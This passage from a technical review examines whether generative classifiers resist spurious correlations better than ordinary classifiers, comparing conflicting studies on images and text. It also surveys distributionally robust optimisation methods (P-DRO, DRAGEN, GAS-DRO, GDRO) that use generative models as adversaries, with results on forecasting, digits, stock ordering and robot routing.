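Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with ERM and three methods for countering spurious correlations: Just Train Twice, class balancing, and Learning from Failure, which uses a deliberately biased network to find the examples that a second network should focus on. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Accuracy under shift means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy in the worst region in later years for FMoW, the satellite images from WILDS.

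| Dataset | ERM, no shift | Generative, no shift | ERM, shift | Best of the three methods, shift | Generative, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under shift on every dataset, though on CelebA it beat class balancing by only 0.5 points. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it was more accurate both with and without the shift, and its results lay on the same trend line as the other classifiers'. On CelebA and CivilComments, its results lay above the line, so it had effective robustness. The Camelyon17 results were too noisy to tell whether it had effective robustness there.

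These scores can't be compared with those of pretrained networks. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch and tuned it without group labels, using class-balanced accuracy on data without the shift. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, but with a network pretrained on ImageNet and with group labels for both training and tuning. The ERM score of 32.2% shows how much harder the task is for a network trained from scratch on 4,795 images. Li and colleagues also didn't test group DRO, so their comparison doesn't show whether it or the generative classifier would score higher under equal conditions.

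The diffusion models relied indirectly on outside data, because they worked on images compressed by a pretrained network. When the researchers replaced this network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice that of ERM. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

Network size doesn't seem to explain the results either. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary image classifier, but larger ordinary classifiers did little or no better than smaller ones. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was smaller than the ordinary one, with 42 million parameters compared with 67 million.

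### Why modelling the whole input might help

An ordinary classifier can use the background to label most Waterbirds images correctly and confidently. Its loss on these images is then close to zero, so training on them teaches it little more about the birds, and it can memorise the few exceptions. A generative classifier has to learn about the birds as well as the background to minimise its loss, which depends on how well it predicts the whole image.

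Li and colleagues tested this explanation on CivilComments by measuring the size of the gradient from each training example. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients from majority examples quickly vanished. In the generative classifier, the gradients from majority and minority examples stayed about equal in size and grew slightly during training.

They also tested whether learning to predict text simply gives a model better features. They moved the label token to the end of the comment, so that the model still learned to predict the text but then predicted the label directly. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same architecture trained only to predict the label and 61.4% with the label at the start. Learning to predict text therefore did not improve accuracy by itself, and the benefit came from scoring the text under each label.

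This explanation is incomplete, because a model that learns everything about the input also learns the spurious feature. Kasa and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They argue that if a spurious feature is strongly linked to a label, the model learns it as part of that label and assigns low probability to examples that lack it. A generative classifier's robustness therefore depends on how much weight it gives each feature.

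### When each approach wins on artificial data

Li and colleagues studied these weights with artificial data. The label $y$ is −1 or +1, and each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,024 noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=\begin{cases}yB&\text{with probability }0.9\\-yB&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2I)$$

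One study compared logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to the examples of each label and assumes both curves have the same spread.

With $\sigma=0.15$, the core feature is enough to identify nearly every label. LDA and logistic regression had similar average accuracy, but LDA did almost as well on the minority, whose spurious feature points to the wrong label, as on the majority. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With $\sigma=0.6$, the core feature is less reliable, and LDA did worse than logistic regression on both measures.

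A calculation for unlimited data helps to explain the reversal. The noise features then get no weight, and LDA predicts the sign of

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}}+4.4\,\frac{x_{\text{spu}}}{B}$$

With $\sigma=0.15$, a typical core value of 1 adds 89 to the score, so the 4.4 from the spurious feature hardly matters. With $\sigma=0.6$, the same core value adds only 5.6, and LDA misclassifies about 37% of the minority. The ideal weight for average accuracy would be $\log 9\approx2.2$, which would reduce the minority error to about 16%. LDA's weight is too large because LDA assumes the spurious feature follows a bell curve, when it takes only two values. Logistic regression doesn't make this assumption and would find the ideal weight with enough data.

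With only 32 training examples, which method did better also depended on the strength of the noise. Logistic regression had higher average and minority accuracy when the noise was weak, but it overfitted when the noise was strong, and LDA then did better on both. In between, logistic regression had the higher average accuracy and LDA the higher minority accuracy, as on CelebA and CivilComments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities are hard to relate to real images or text, so a developer can't yet use the analysis to choose a method in advance.

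### The opposite result on text

Kasa and colleagues at Amazon object that LDA has an unfair advantage, because its solution comes from a formula that suits Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression finds its solution step by step. They therefore trained two small neural networks by gradient descent on similar artificial data. The ordinary network had 17,410 parameters, and the generative one, a type called MADE, had 18,440. MADE predicted each feature from the label and the features before it.

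The ordinary network had higher average and worst-group accuracy than the generative network, regardless of the amount of training data. Adding noise features barely affected the ordinary network but reduced the generative network's accuracy nearly to chance. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern.

This result may have more to do with how hard a density is to learn than with spurious correlations. The noise features have the same distribution under both labels, so a generative model that had learned their distribution perfectly would ignore them when choosing a label. A network whose accuracy drops to chance when they are added has failed to learn this. This failure is still a practical weakness, because real images and text also contain much that is irrelevant to the label.

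To test the classifiers on real language, Kasa and colleagues used film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in Gen Z slang or in Shakespearean English, and made slang increasingly common among the positive training examples. They then compared GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, with BERT.

The generative classifier had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every strength of the correlation. When 90% of the training examples followed the pattern, its worst-group accuracy was near zero, compared with about 0.27 for BERT. Both reportedly had an overall accuracy of about 0.90, probably measured on data that keep the training correlation. If the test set had randomly assigned styles, the worst group would make up about a quarter of the examples, and near-zero accuracy on it would limit the generative classifier's overall accuracy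 to about 0.75.

Rewriting a sentence in a different style is a hard test for a generative classifier, because the style can change nearly every word while the sentiment may depend on only a few. If the classifier adds up evidence from all the words, the evidence for the style can therefore outweigh the evidence for the sentiment.

On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues also tested two models that they call pseudo-generative. One is GPT-2 with the label placed after the text, and the other learns to fill in hidden words, including the label. Both learn to predict text as well as labels, but classify by predicting the label in a single pass. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first three columns show models trained from scratch, with their parameter counts.

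| Model | 3.3 million | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label before text | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label after text | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Fill-in model | 0.0 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |

The zeros aren't evidence of a demographic shortcut. The smallest generative model and the smallest fill-in model both had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833, exactly what a classifier would score by labelling every comment non-toxic. The larger generative models were only slightly better, with overall accuracies of about 90%, so they may have missed toxic comments in general and not just those that mention particular identities.

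### What could explain the disagreement

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the artificial data | 90% | 90% |
| Noise features | About 1,000 | 2 to 64 |
| Generative classifier for the artificial data | LDA, solved by formula | Network trained by gradient descent |
| Real data | Four image datasets and one of text | Two text datasets |
| Criterion for choosing models on CivilComments | Class-balanced accuracy | F1 weighted by class size |

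The number of noise features partly explains why the two studies conflict on artificial data, since the analysis of LDA also predicts that an ordinary classifier does better when there is little noise. But more noise favoured LDA, whereas it increased the generative network's disadvantage, so the way the generative model learns seems to matter too. The strength of the correlation can't explain the conflict, because it was the same in both studies.

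The difference between images and text can't be the whole explanation either, because the two groups disagree about CivilComments. A plausible cause of that disagreement is the tuning criterion. Most comments are non-toxic, so F1 weighted by class size favours models that do well on non-toxic comments, while class-balanced accuracy gives both classes equal importance. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 79.8%, well below the 88.6% it would have scored by always answering "non-toxic". It probably flagged many more comments as toxic, which would raise accuracy on toxic comments about minorities even if the model still relied on identity words.

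The two studies also found different effects from placing the label after the text. Li and colleagues found no benefit over the same architecture trained only on labels. Kasa and colleagues found a gain of about 10 points, but they compared it with BERT, so the gain may come from the architecture.

A decisive experiment on CivilComments would train one architecture from scratch in three ways: with the label before the text, with the label after it, and with a loss on the label alone. It would need several random seeds, since Kasa and colleagues used only one for their text models. It would select models once by class-balanced accuracy and once by weighted F1, then adjust the decision thresholds so that every model flagged the same share of comments. The results would support Li and colleagues if the label-first model had the highest worst-group accuracy under both criteria, and Kasa and colleagues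 if it had the lowest under both. If the ranking changed with the criterion, that would suggest that tuning caused the conflicting results.

### Large pretrained image generators

Large text-to-image models can classify images without further training, using a prompt for each label. In 2023, Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to classify ObjectNet's household objects. It was right 43.4% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a small CLIP model and 69.2% for a much larger one, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. An ordinary network trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion was right 5.2% of the time. The models' training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generative classification.

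A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet allows a fairer test. It scored 30.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, while the best ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.8%. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-A was 15 to 25 points, but it had none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Li and colleagues note that the model may simply make different mistakes from the ResNet-50 used to select the images. A lower-resolution version scored only 20.0%, so the advantage also depended on image resolution.

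*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested three text-to-image models on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. Average accuracy was 0.71 for the diffusion model Imagen, 0.69 for Stable Diffusion and 0.58 for the autoregressive model Parti. A very large ordinary classifier trained on four billion images reached 0.80. The generative models stood out more on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When Imagen's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

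Much of this preference for shape may come from the noise used in diffusion. When Jaini and colleagues added such noise to a ResNet-50's training and test images, the network classified by shape 78% of the time instead of 21%. Its average accuracy on the 17 datasets fell from 0.56 to 0.43, so classifying by shape doesn't guarantee robustness.

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, also suspect that denoising matters more than the generative objective. They compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 100 of its classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image.

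| Classifier | Operations (billions) | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.9 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer | 16.9 | 94.2 | 52.0 | 21.7 |
| Diffusion classifier | 415,056 | 90.3 | 53.7 | 16.2 |
| Autoregressive classifier | 4,649 | 89.3 | 34.0 | 10.0 |

The diffusion classifier did well on sketches, but the autoregressive one did worse than every ordinary classifier in the comparison. Its only clear advantage under shift was over the ResNets on ImageNet-A.

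Diffusion classifiers can depend even more on backgrounds than ordinary models do. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) gave objects backgrounds with a conflicting texture. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4% for Stable Diffusion 2, but only from 97.5% to 90.1% for OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder. They explain that the denoising error is a sum over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh the object. By contrast, the diffusion model that did well on Waterbirds had learned the labels from the dataset itself and didn't depend on prompts and associations from web images.

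Better generators don't always make better classifiers. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could match images to descriptions of several objects, their attributes and their positions. Stable Diffusion 3 generates such scenes better than earlier versions but was less accurate at classifying them (39% compared with 43%). Each model did well on images it had generated and much worse on images from other versions, especially those from Stable Diffusion 3. Diffusion classifiers can therefore be vulnerable to distribution shift too. Reweighting the noise levels recovered much of the lost accuracy but required 5% of the labelled target data.

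### The cost of each prediction

An ordinary classifier needs one pass through its network per image, while a diffusion classifier needs one for every combination of label and noise draw. With two labels and 100 draws, as on Waterbirds, it needs 200 passes. Discarding unlikely labels early reduces this number. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, Li and colleagues tried each breed with 25 draws, then gave the best five another 225 each. Each image took 2,050 passes instead of 9,250, which ran in 18 seconds on one graphics card. With the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, one image still took about 1,000 seconds.

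The autoregressive classifier of Chen and colleagues needs about 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, because it computes the probability of an image in one pass per label and uses a coarse version of the image to rule out most labels. It still needs over 1,000 times as many operations as a ResNet-50. Computation is much less of an obstacle for text with two labels, since a language model needs only two passes per comment.

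## Generative models as the adversary in robust optimisation

An adversary that only reweights training examples can't produce new kinds of input, and one that alters inputs freely can produce some that would never occur. Several methods try to avoid both problems by restricting the adversary to distributions that a generative model can produce. If the model has learned what realistic data look like, the adversary should be able to produce inputs outside the support of the training data without producing unrealistic ones.

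The best-developed method of this kind, GAS-DRO, cut the error of a forecasting model by 64% compared with ordinary training. But training on generated data without an adversary cut it by 40%. The tests so far are small, and in a later comparison by other researchers, GAS-DRO did much worse than training without robust optimisation.

### Early generative adversaries

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a neural network as the adversary. In its method, P-DRO, an autoregressive language model $q_\psi$ assigns a probability to each sentence-label pair. The classifier and the language model train together, the classifier to lower its loss and the language model to raise it. A limit on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to the data distribution.

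Michel and colleagues train the classifier on real sentences and weight each one by $q_\psi(x,y)/q_{\psi_0}(x,y)$, where $q_{\psi_0}$ is the language model before adversarial training. They decided against training on sentences sampled from the adversary because, if it started producing invalid examples, the classifier would have nothing else to learn from.

Raising the expected loss directly made the adversary's training unstable. Michel and colleagues therefore train it to imitate the real data with extra weight on difficult examples:

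$$\min_\psi\ -\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the data distribution, $\tau$ is a temperature and $Z$ rescales the weights. This reverses the direction of a KL divergence in the original problem, which they call "a rather crude approximation". To choose among classifiers, they test each one against adversaries saved during training and keep the one with the lowest worst-case loss. This rule needs no group labels. The method produced more robust models than comparable baselines on film reviews with an artificial spurious correlation and on toxicity detection.

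*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022), by the same three researchers, replaces the generative model with a network that outputs the weights. They found these weights less sensitive to noisy training data than weights set separately for each example, though training a second network takes more computation. Neither version can prepare a classifier for inputs outside the support of the training data.

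Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, went beyond the training data with a method for robots called DRAGEN. An autoencoder compresses each training environment, such as a mug that the robot must grasp, into a code. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around these codes, and the adversary looks for the code $z$ that maximises

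$$\tilde C_z(\pi)-\lambda\,\|z-z_0\|_2$$

where $z_0$ is the code of a real environment, $\pi$ is the robot's control policy and $\lambda$ is the penalty on movement. The predicted cost $\tilde C_z$ comes from a small network, because the simulator that measures the true cost isn't differentiable. Decoding the new $z$ gives a harder environment, such as a mug with a smaller opening. The method adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and the autoencoder, and repeats the search.

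The cost network trains together with the autoencoder, and a limit on how steeply its output can change keeps environments of very different difficulty apart in the code space. Otherwise the adversary might use up its budget on changes of colour, which don't affect grasping. In simulation, the policies generalised well to new objects and, in a pendulum task, to new backdrops. On a real robot, DRAGEN grasped objects better than domain randomisation, which randomly varies preset properties of the simulator. Ren and Majumdar acknowledge that an autoencoder isn't strictly a generative model, so a code near a real one isn't guaranteed to decode to something realistic.

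*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents FlowDRO, which uses a flow model, an invertible network that moves data points along continuous paths, to carry the data to the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The result is a continuous distribution from which one can draw new samples. But the Wasserstein ball still determines which distributions are allowed, and the flow only represents the one that the search finds.

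### Two directions of the KL divergence

GAS-DRO instead defines the ambiguity set through the generator's own training loss. To see why this allows new inputs, it helps to compare the two directions of the KL divergence between the data distribution $P_0$ and the adversary's distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P_0)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{Q}{P_0}\Big],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\log\frac{P_0}{Q}\Big]$$

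The KL sets used for reweighting limit $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P_0)$, which is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to inputs that the data distribution rules out. By contrast, $D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\|Q)$ is infinite if $Q$ rules out inputs that do occur in the data, but it can stay small when $Q$ adds new ones. Suppose half of the training images show cows in fields and half show cows in barns:

| Adversary's distribution | $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\Vert P_0)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\Vert Q)$ |
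|---|---|---|
| 45% fields, 45% barns, 10% beaches | Infinite | 0.11 |
| Barns only | 0.69 | Infinite |

A limit on $D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\|Q)$ lets the adversary add beaches but stops it from dropping fields. However, it restricts only how much probability goes to new inputs, not what they look like. Moving 10% of the probability to images of random noise would also give a divergence of 0.11. The method therefore has to rely on the generator to keep the new inputs realistic.

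### How GAS-DRO finds the worst distribution

Wen and Yang (2025) first built the method for diffusion models in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*. They extended it to variational autoencoders and other likelihood-based generators in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, and named it GAS-DRO, for DRO with a generative ambiguity set.

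Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution that a generator with parameters $\theta$ produces. The divergence from the data to the generator is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\|P_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\log P_\theta(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\log P_0(x)]$$

The second term doesn't depend on the generator. The first is lower when the generator gives real data a higher probability, and likelihood-based generators already train on an upper bound for it. This leads to

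$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\|P_\theta)\ \le\ J(\theta,P_0)+R+C$$

where $J$ is the reconstruction loss. For a diffusion model, $J$ is the weighted squared error in predicting the noise added to real examples. $R$ measures how far fully noised data are from pure noise, which is close to zero by design, and $C$ is a constant. Limiting $J$ therefore limits the divergence, and GAS-DRO solves

$$\min_w\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}[f(w,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta,P_0)\le\epsilon$$

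Here $f(w,x)$ is the loss of a predictor with parameters $w$. The adversary may alter the generator as long as the generator's reconstruction loss on real data stays within the budget $\epsilon$. Since $C$ depends on the unknown entropy of the data, a budget of 0.015 doesn't correspond to a KL divergence of 0.015.

Training starts with a generator fitted to the real data. Each round then has four steps:

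1. Generate examples and compute the predictor's loss on each.
2. Change the generator to increase $\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[f(w,x)]-\mu J(\theta,P_0)$, where the multiplier $\mu$ sets the penalty on poor reconstruction.
3. Raise $\mu$ if the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget and lower it otherwise, then repeat the first two steps several times.
4. Generate a dataset from the altered generator and train the predictor on it.

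Changing the generator is difficult because the expected loss depends on $\theta$ only through which examples the generator happens to produce. The method borrows a solution from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[f(w,x_0)]=\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}\big[f(w,x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(x_{0:T})\big]$$

The path $x_{0:T}$ runs from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished example $x_0$. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a mean $m_\theta$ and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the log-probability of a path is, up to a constant,

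$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|x_{t-1}-m_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

If a path ends in an example with a high loss, the update makes similar paths more probable. The experiments used proximal policy optimisation, a variant that limits the size of each update, and altered only the last 15 of 500 denoising steps to save computation. Late steps usually determine fine detail, so this shortcut may restrict how much the generated examples can change.

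Unlike P-DRO, GAS-DRO trains the predictor on generated examples. In forecasting, each generated sequence includes the value to be predicted, so if the generator gets the relation between past and future wrong, the predictor will learn that error.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Wen and Yang prove that after $K$ updates of the multiplier, the average expected loss the adversary reaches is within a multiple of $1/\sqrt K$ of the highest possible under the constraint. The average reconstruction loss exceeds the budget by at most a similar amount. The proof assumes that each update to the generator solves the penalised problem in step 2 exactly. For a neural network that problem is non-concave, so a few rounds of gradient ascent may stop far from the best solution.

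A second theorem covers the whole procedure. If the predictor's loss is bounded, smooth and not too steep in the parameters $w$, training gets close to a stationary point, within a margin set by the adversary's remaining error and the error from using finitely many generated examples. A stationary point needn't be the best predictor. Wen and Yang state in the 2025 paper that global convergence is usually difficult to guarantee, and they argue only for local convergence.

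### Forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity

The main test was to forecast the carbon emitted per unit of electricity from its recent history. Wen and Yang trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. They tested on California in 2021 and 2022 and on Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2024, which gave 14 test sets of 312 sequences each. All methods used the same small recurrent network as the predictor.

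| Method | Average squared error | Error on worst test set | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Ordinary training with diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |
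| GAS-DRO, variational autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 |

GAS-DRO with a diffusion model had the lowest error of the seven main methods on every test set. But adding generated data to ordinary training, with no adversary, achieved 62% of the improvement in average error and did better on average than KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO. With only 438 training sequences, the predictor probably overfitted, which is when Zheng and colleagues found generated data most useful. Adding the adversary reduced the average error further, from 0.0271 to 0.0163, which is still a large drop.

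The comparison may be somewhat unfair to P-DRO, because the method needs the probability of each example, which the diffusion model used in this test can only approximate.

Wen and Yang set the budget to 0.015 because this gave the best average result on their validation datasets. Error was higher with smaller budgets, which kept the generator too close to the training data, and with larger ones, which trained the predictor for irrelevant distributions. If the validation datasets included regions other than California, the reported errors are too low, although the competing methods had the same advantage.

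The Wasserstein distance between training and test data wasn't a reliable measure of difficulty, which limits its use as a guide to the budget. The Queensland data from 2021 was the furthest from the training data, at 0.305, while the 2023 data was at 0.203. Yet every method had a higher error on the 2023 data, and GAS-DRO's error was almost three times as high as on the 2021 data.

Further tests added noise to the data. Masking 30% of each sequence raised GAS-DRO's average error only from 0.0163 to 0.0174, while the error from ordinary training rose from 0.0450 to 0.0782. Oddly, GAS-DRO's error on Queensland in 2023 fell from 0.0509 to 0.0426 when part of the input was missing, so the predictor was probably making poor use of that part.

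Training the diffusion version took about 13 times as long as ordinary training and needed 12.2 gigabytes of graphics memory. The variational autoencoder version was almost as accurate on average, did better on the worst test set, and took about a quarter of the time. The 130 seconds for training with generated data probably leave out the time needed to train the generator. The extra time and memory are needed only during training, since all the methods use the same predictor afterwards.

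### Digits and computing capacity

Wen and Yang also trained a classifier on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested it on MNIST and USPS, a set of handwritten digits from mail, with and without added noise. Here GAS-DRO used a variational autoencoder to encode real digits, shifted the codes slightly and decoded them with the altered decoder. Accuracy on unaltered USPS images was 71.8%, compared with 65.5% for Wasserstein DRO, 64.1% for DRAGEN and 60.2% for ordinary training. Averaged over all eight test sets, GAS-DRO scored 71.5%, DRAGEN 68.3% and ordinary training 62.0%.

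The classifier was tiny, with one hidden layer of eight units, and the images were reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. In the experiment by Volpi and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 78.9% on USPS after training on 10,000 MNIST images. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a larger network and more data could help more than the adversary did. The augmentation baseline for the tiny classifier used images with random noise added rather than generated images, so the result doesn't show how much the worst-case search contributed.

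In *3D-Learning*, Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) apply the same kind of adversary to a predictor whose forecasts guide a decision. In their case study, the operator of a language model service predicts how many tokens users will need and reserves computing capacity. Reserving too little degrades the service, while reserving too much wastes energy. The training loss penalises forecasting errors according to the harm done by the resulting decisions.

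The training data were records of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023, and the test data were conversations and coding requests from 2023 and 2024. Regret, the share of the best achievable benefit that the operator loses, averaged 0.164 for the new method, 0.261 for KL-DRO, 0.277 for the better of two noise-based augmentations, 0.335 for Wasserstein DRO and 0.363 without robust training. The benefit and energy costs were calculated with formulas rather than measured on a running service.

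Most of this gain seems to come from the adversary, because training on decision costs reduced regret by only 6.1% compared with training the same robust method on squared error. Altering more of the denoising steps also reduced average regret, from 0.189 with the last 5 steps to 0.164 with 10 and 0.155 with 15. This supports the suspicion that altering only a few steps restricts the adversary. Training took 4,900 seconds, compared with about 2,100 without robust optimisation.

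### Robust decisions from a frozen generator

GAS-DRO needs the generator's reconstruction loss and training data, which users of a proprietary model don't have. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) presents GDRO, a method unrelated to group DRO that needs only samples from the generator. It leaves the original generator unchanged and trains a second one as the adversary. GDRO chooses a single decision for the current context, such as tomorrow's stock order given the last ten days of sales, rather than training a predictor.

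Reconstruction loss is also averaged over all contexts, so it can be low even if the generator is badly wrong in a rare one. GDRO addresses this by comparing the two generators' outputs only in the context where the user has to decide.

The comparison uses the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. Its starting point is the cheapest plan $\pi$ for turning $P$ into $Q$, with a penalty that favours spreading the probability widely:

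$$\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(y,y')]+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\big\}$$

The cost $c$ is the squared distance between two outcomes. $P\otimes Q$ is the plan that pairs outcomes at random, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls towards it. The penalty makes the result quick to compute and differentiable, but it also gives a distribution a positive cost of turning into itself. For a distribution split evenly between 0 and 1, that cost approaches 0.5 as $\lambda$ grows. Subtracting these self-costs corrects the problem:

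$$S_\lambda(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(Q,Q)$$

The divergence of a distribution from itself is now zero, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, $S_\lambda$ approaches the squared Wasserstein distance. GDRO chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst adversarial generator whose divergence from the original is at most $\rho$. As in GAS-DRO, a multiplier enforces the limit.

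The radius $\rho$ limits how much the adversary can raise the average loss. If moving an outcome by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$, then with $M$ samples from each generator the increase is at most $L\sqrt{\rho+\lambda\log M}$, whatever the decision.

Zhang and colleagues tested GDRO on two problems. In the first, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand, as in Scarf's newsvendor problem. The researchers used artificial data with rare contexts in which demand could be unusually high, and real sales of 20 products from M5, a retail dataset. In the second, a robot plans a route among pedestrians whose movements come from SocialGAN, a published generator of walking paths. The evaluation compared the planned route with the pedestrians' recorded paths, without a physical robot. Regret in the table is the extra cost compared with a seller who knows the true distribution of demand.

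| Method | Regret in rare contexts | Average cost, M5 | Collisions in 200 tasks | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust optimisation | 22.6 | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
| KL reweighting | 26.6 | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 18.4 | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 15.9 | 1,712 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GDRO | 9.0 | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

GDRO cut regret in rare contexts by 60% and halved the number of collisions, but regret was a small part of the total cost, which fell by only 2.5%. On the real sales data, GDRO's cost was 2.2% lower than without robust optimisation and 0.8% lower than with Wasserstein DRO.

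On those sales, GAS-DRO cost 39% more than using no robust optimisation. It ordered 86 units on average instead of 65, and although it rarely ran out of stock, the surplus cost more than the shortages it avoided. GAS-DRO had done best in its developers' tests but did worst when rival researchers ran it. The two tasks differ, and GAS-DRO depends heavily on its budget, so poor tuning could explain part of the result. Others who use the method could easily tune it poorly too.

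KL reweighting accounts for much of the improvement in the robot tasks. It avoided 8 of the original 22 collisions and GDRO avoided 11, too small a difference to rank them with confidence. GDRO's advantage is clearer for near misses, which fell from 106 to 90 with KL reweighting and to 55 with GDRO. Wasserstein DRO had more collisions than no robust optimisation and often failed to reach the goal. Zhang and colleagues explain that it moved the predicted pedestrians in ways that broke the patterns SocialGAN had learned, so the robot detoured around paths that nobody would walk. This is the best evidence so far that restricting the adversary to a generator can help.

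GDRO doesn't solve the optimisation problem either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence theorem assumes the adversary's search finds the best solution at each step, which gradient ascent may not do. The theorem for the whole procedure also requires the loss to be convex in the decision, which is true for stock orders but not for robot routes.

### Shifts that the generator can't express

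Restricting the adversary to a generator excludes unrealistic inputs only if the generator models realistic ones well, and it may also exclude the shift that occurs. Wen and Yang measure the generator's coverage by the Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ within which it can approximate any possible test distribution. If the loss changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of movement in the input, and the adversary's budget is large enough to include the approximation, even a perfect search may underestimate the worst-case loss by up to $L_x\Gamma$. Larger diffusion models did somewhat better in the forecasting test, with an average error of 0.0163 for the full model and 0.0178 for one half as wide.

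However, a larger model can't supply missing knowledge. The forecasting generator was trained only on the same Californian sequences as the predictor, so it had no information about Queensland's power stations. Its altered sequences could make the predictor less dependent on peculiarities of the Californian data, but they could resemble data from Queensland only by chance.

Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, prove a related limit. A diffusion model has to learn the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy example raises its probability fastest. They ask how accurate the score can be if the model learns from $n$ examples of one distribution and then faces any distribution within Wasserstein distance $r$ of it. For data of a fixed dimension $d$, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order

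$$\frac{1}{n\,(T-t_0)\,t_0^{d/2}}+\frac{r^2}{t_0\,(T-t_0)}$$

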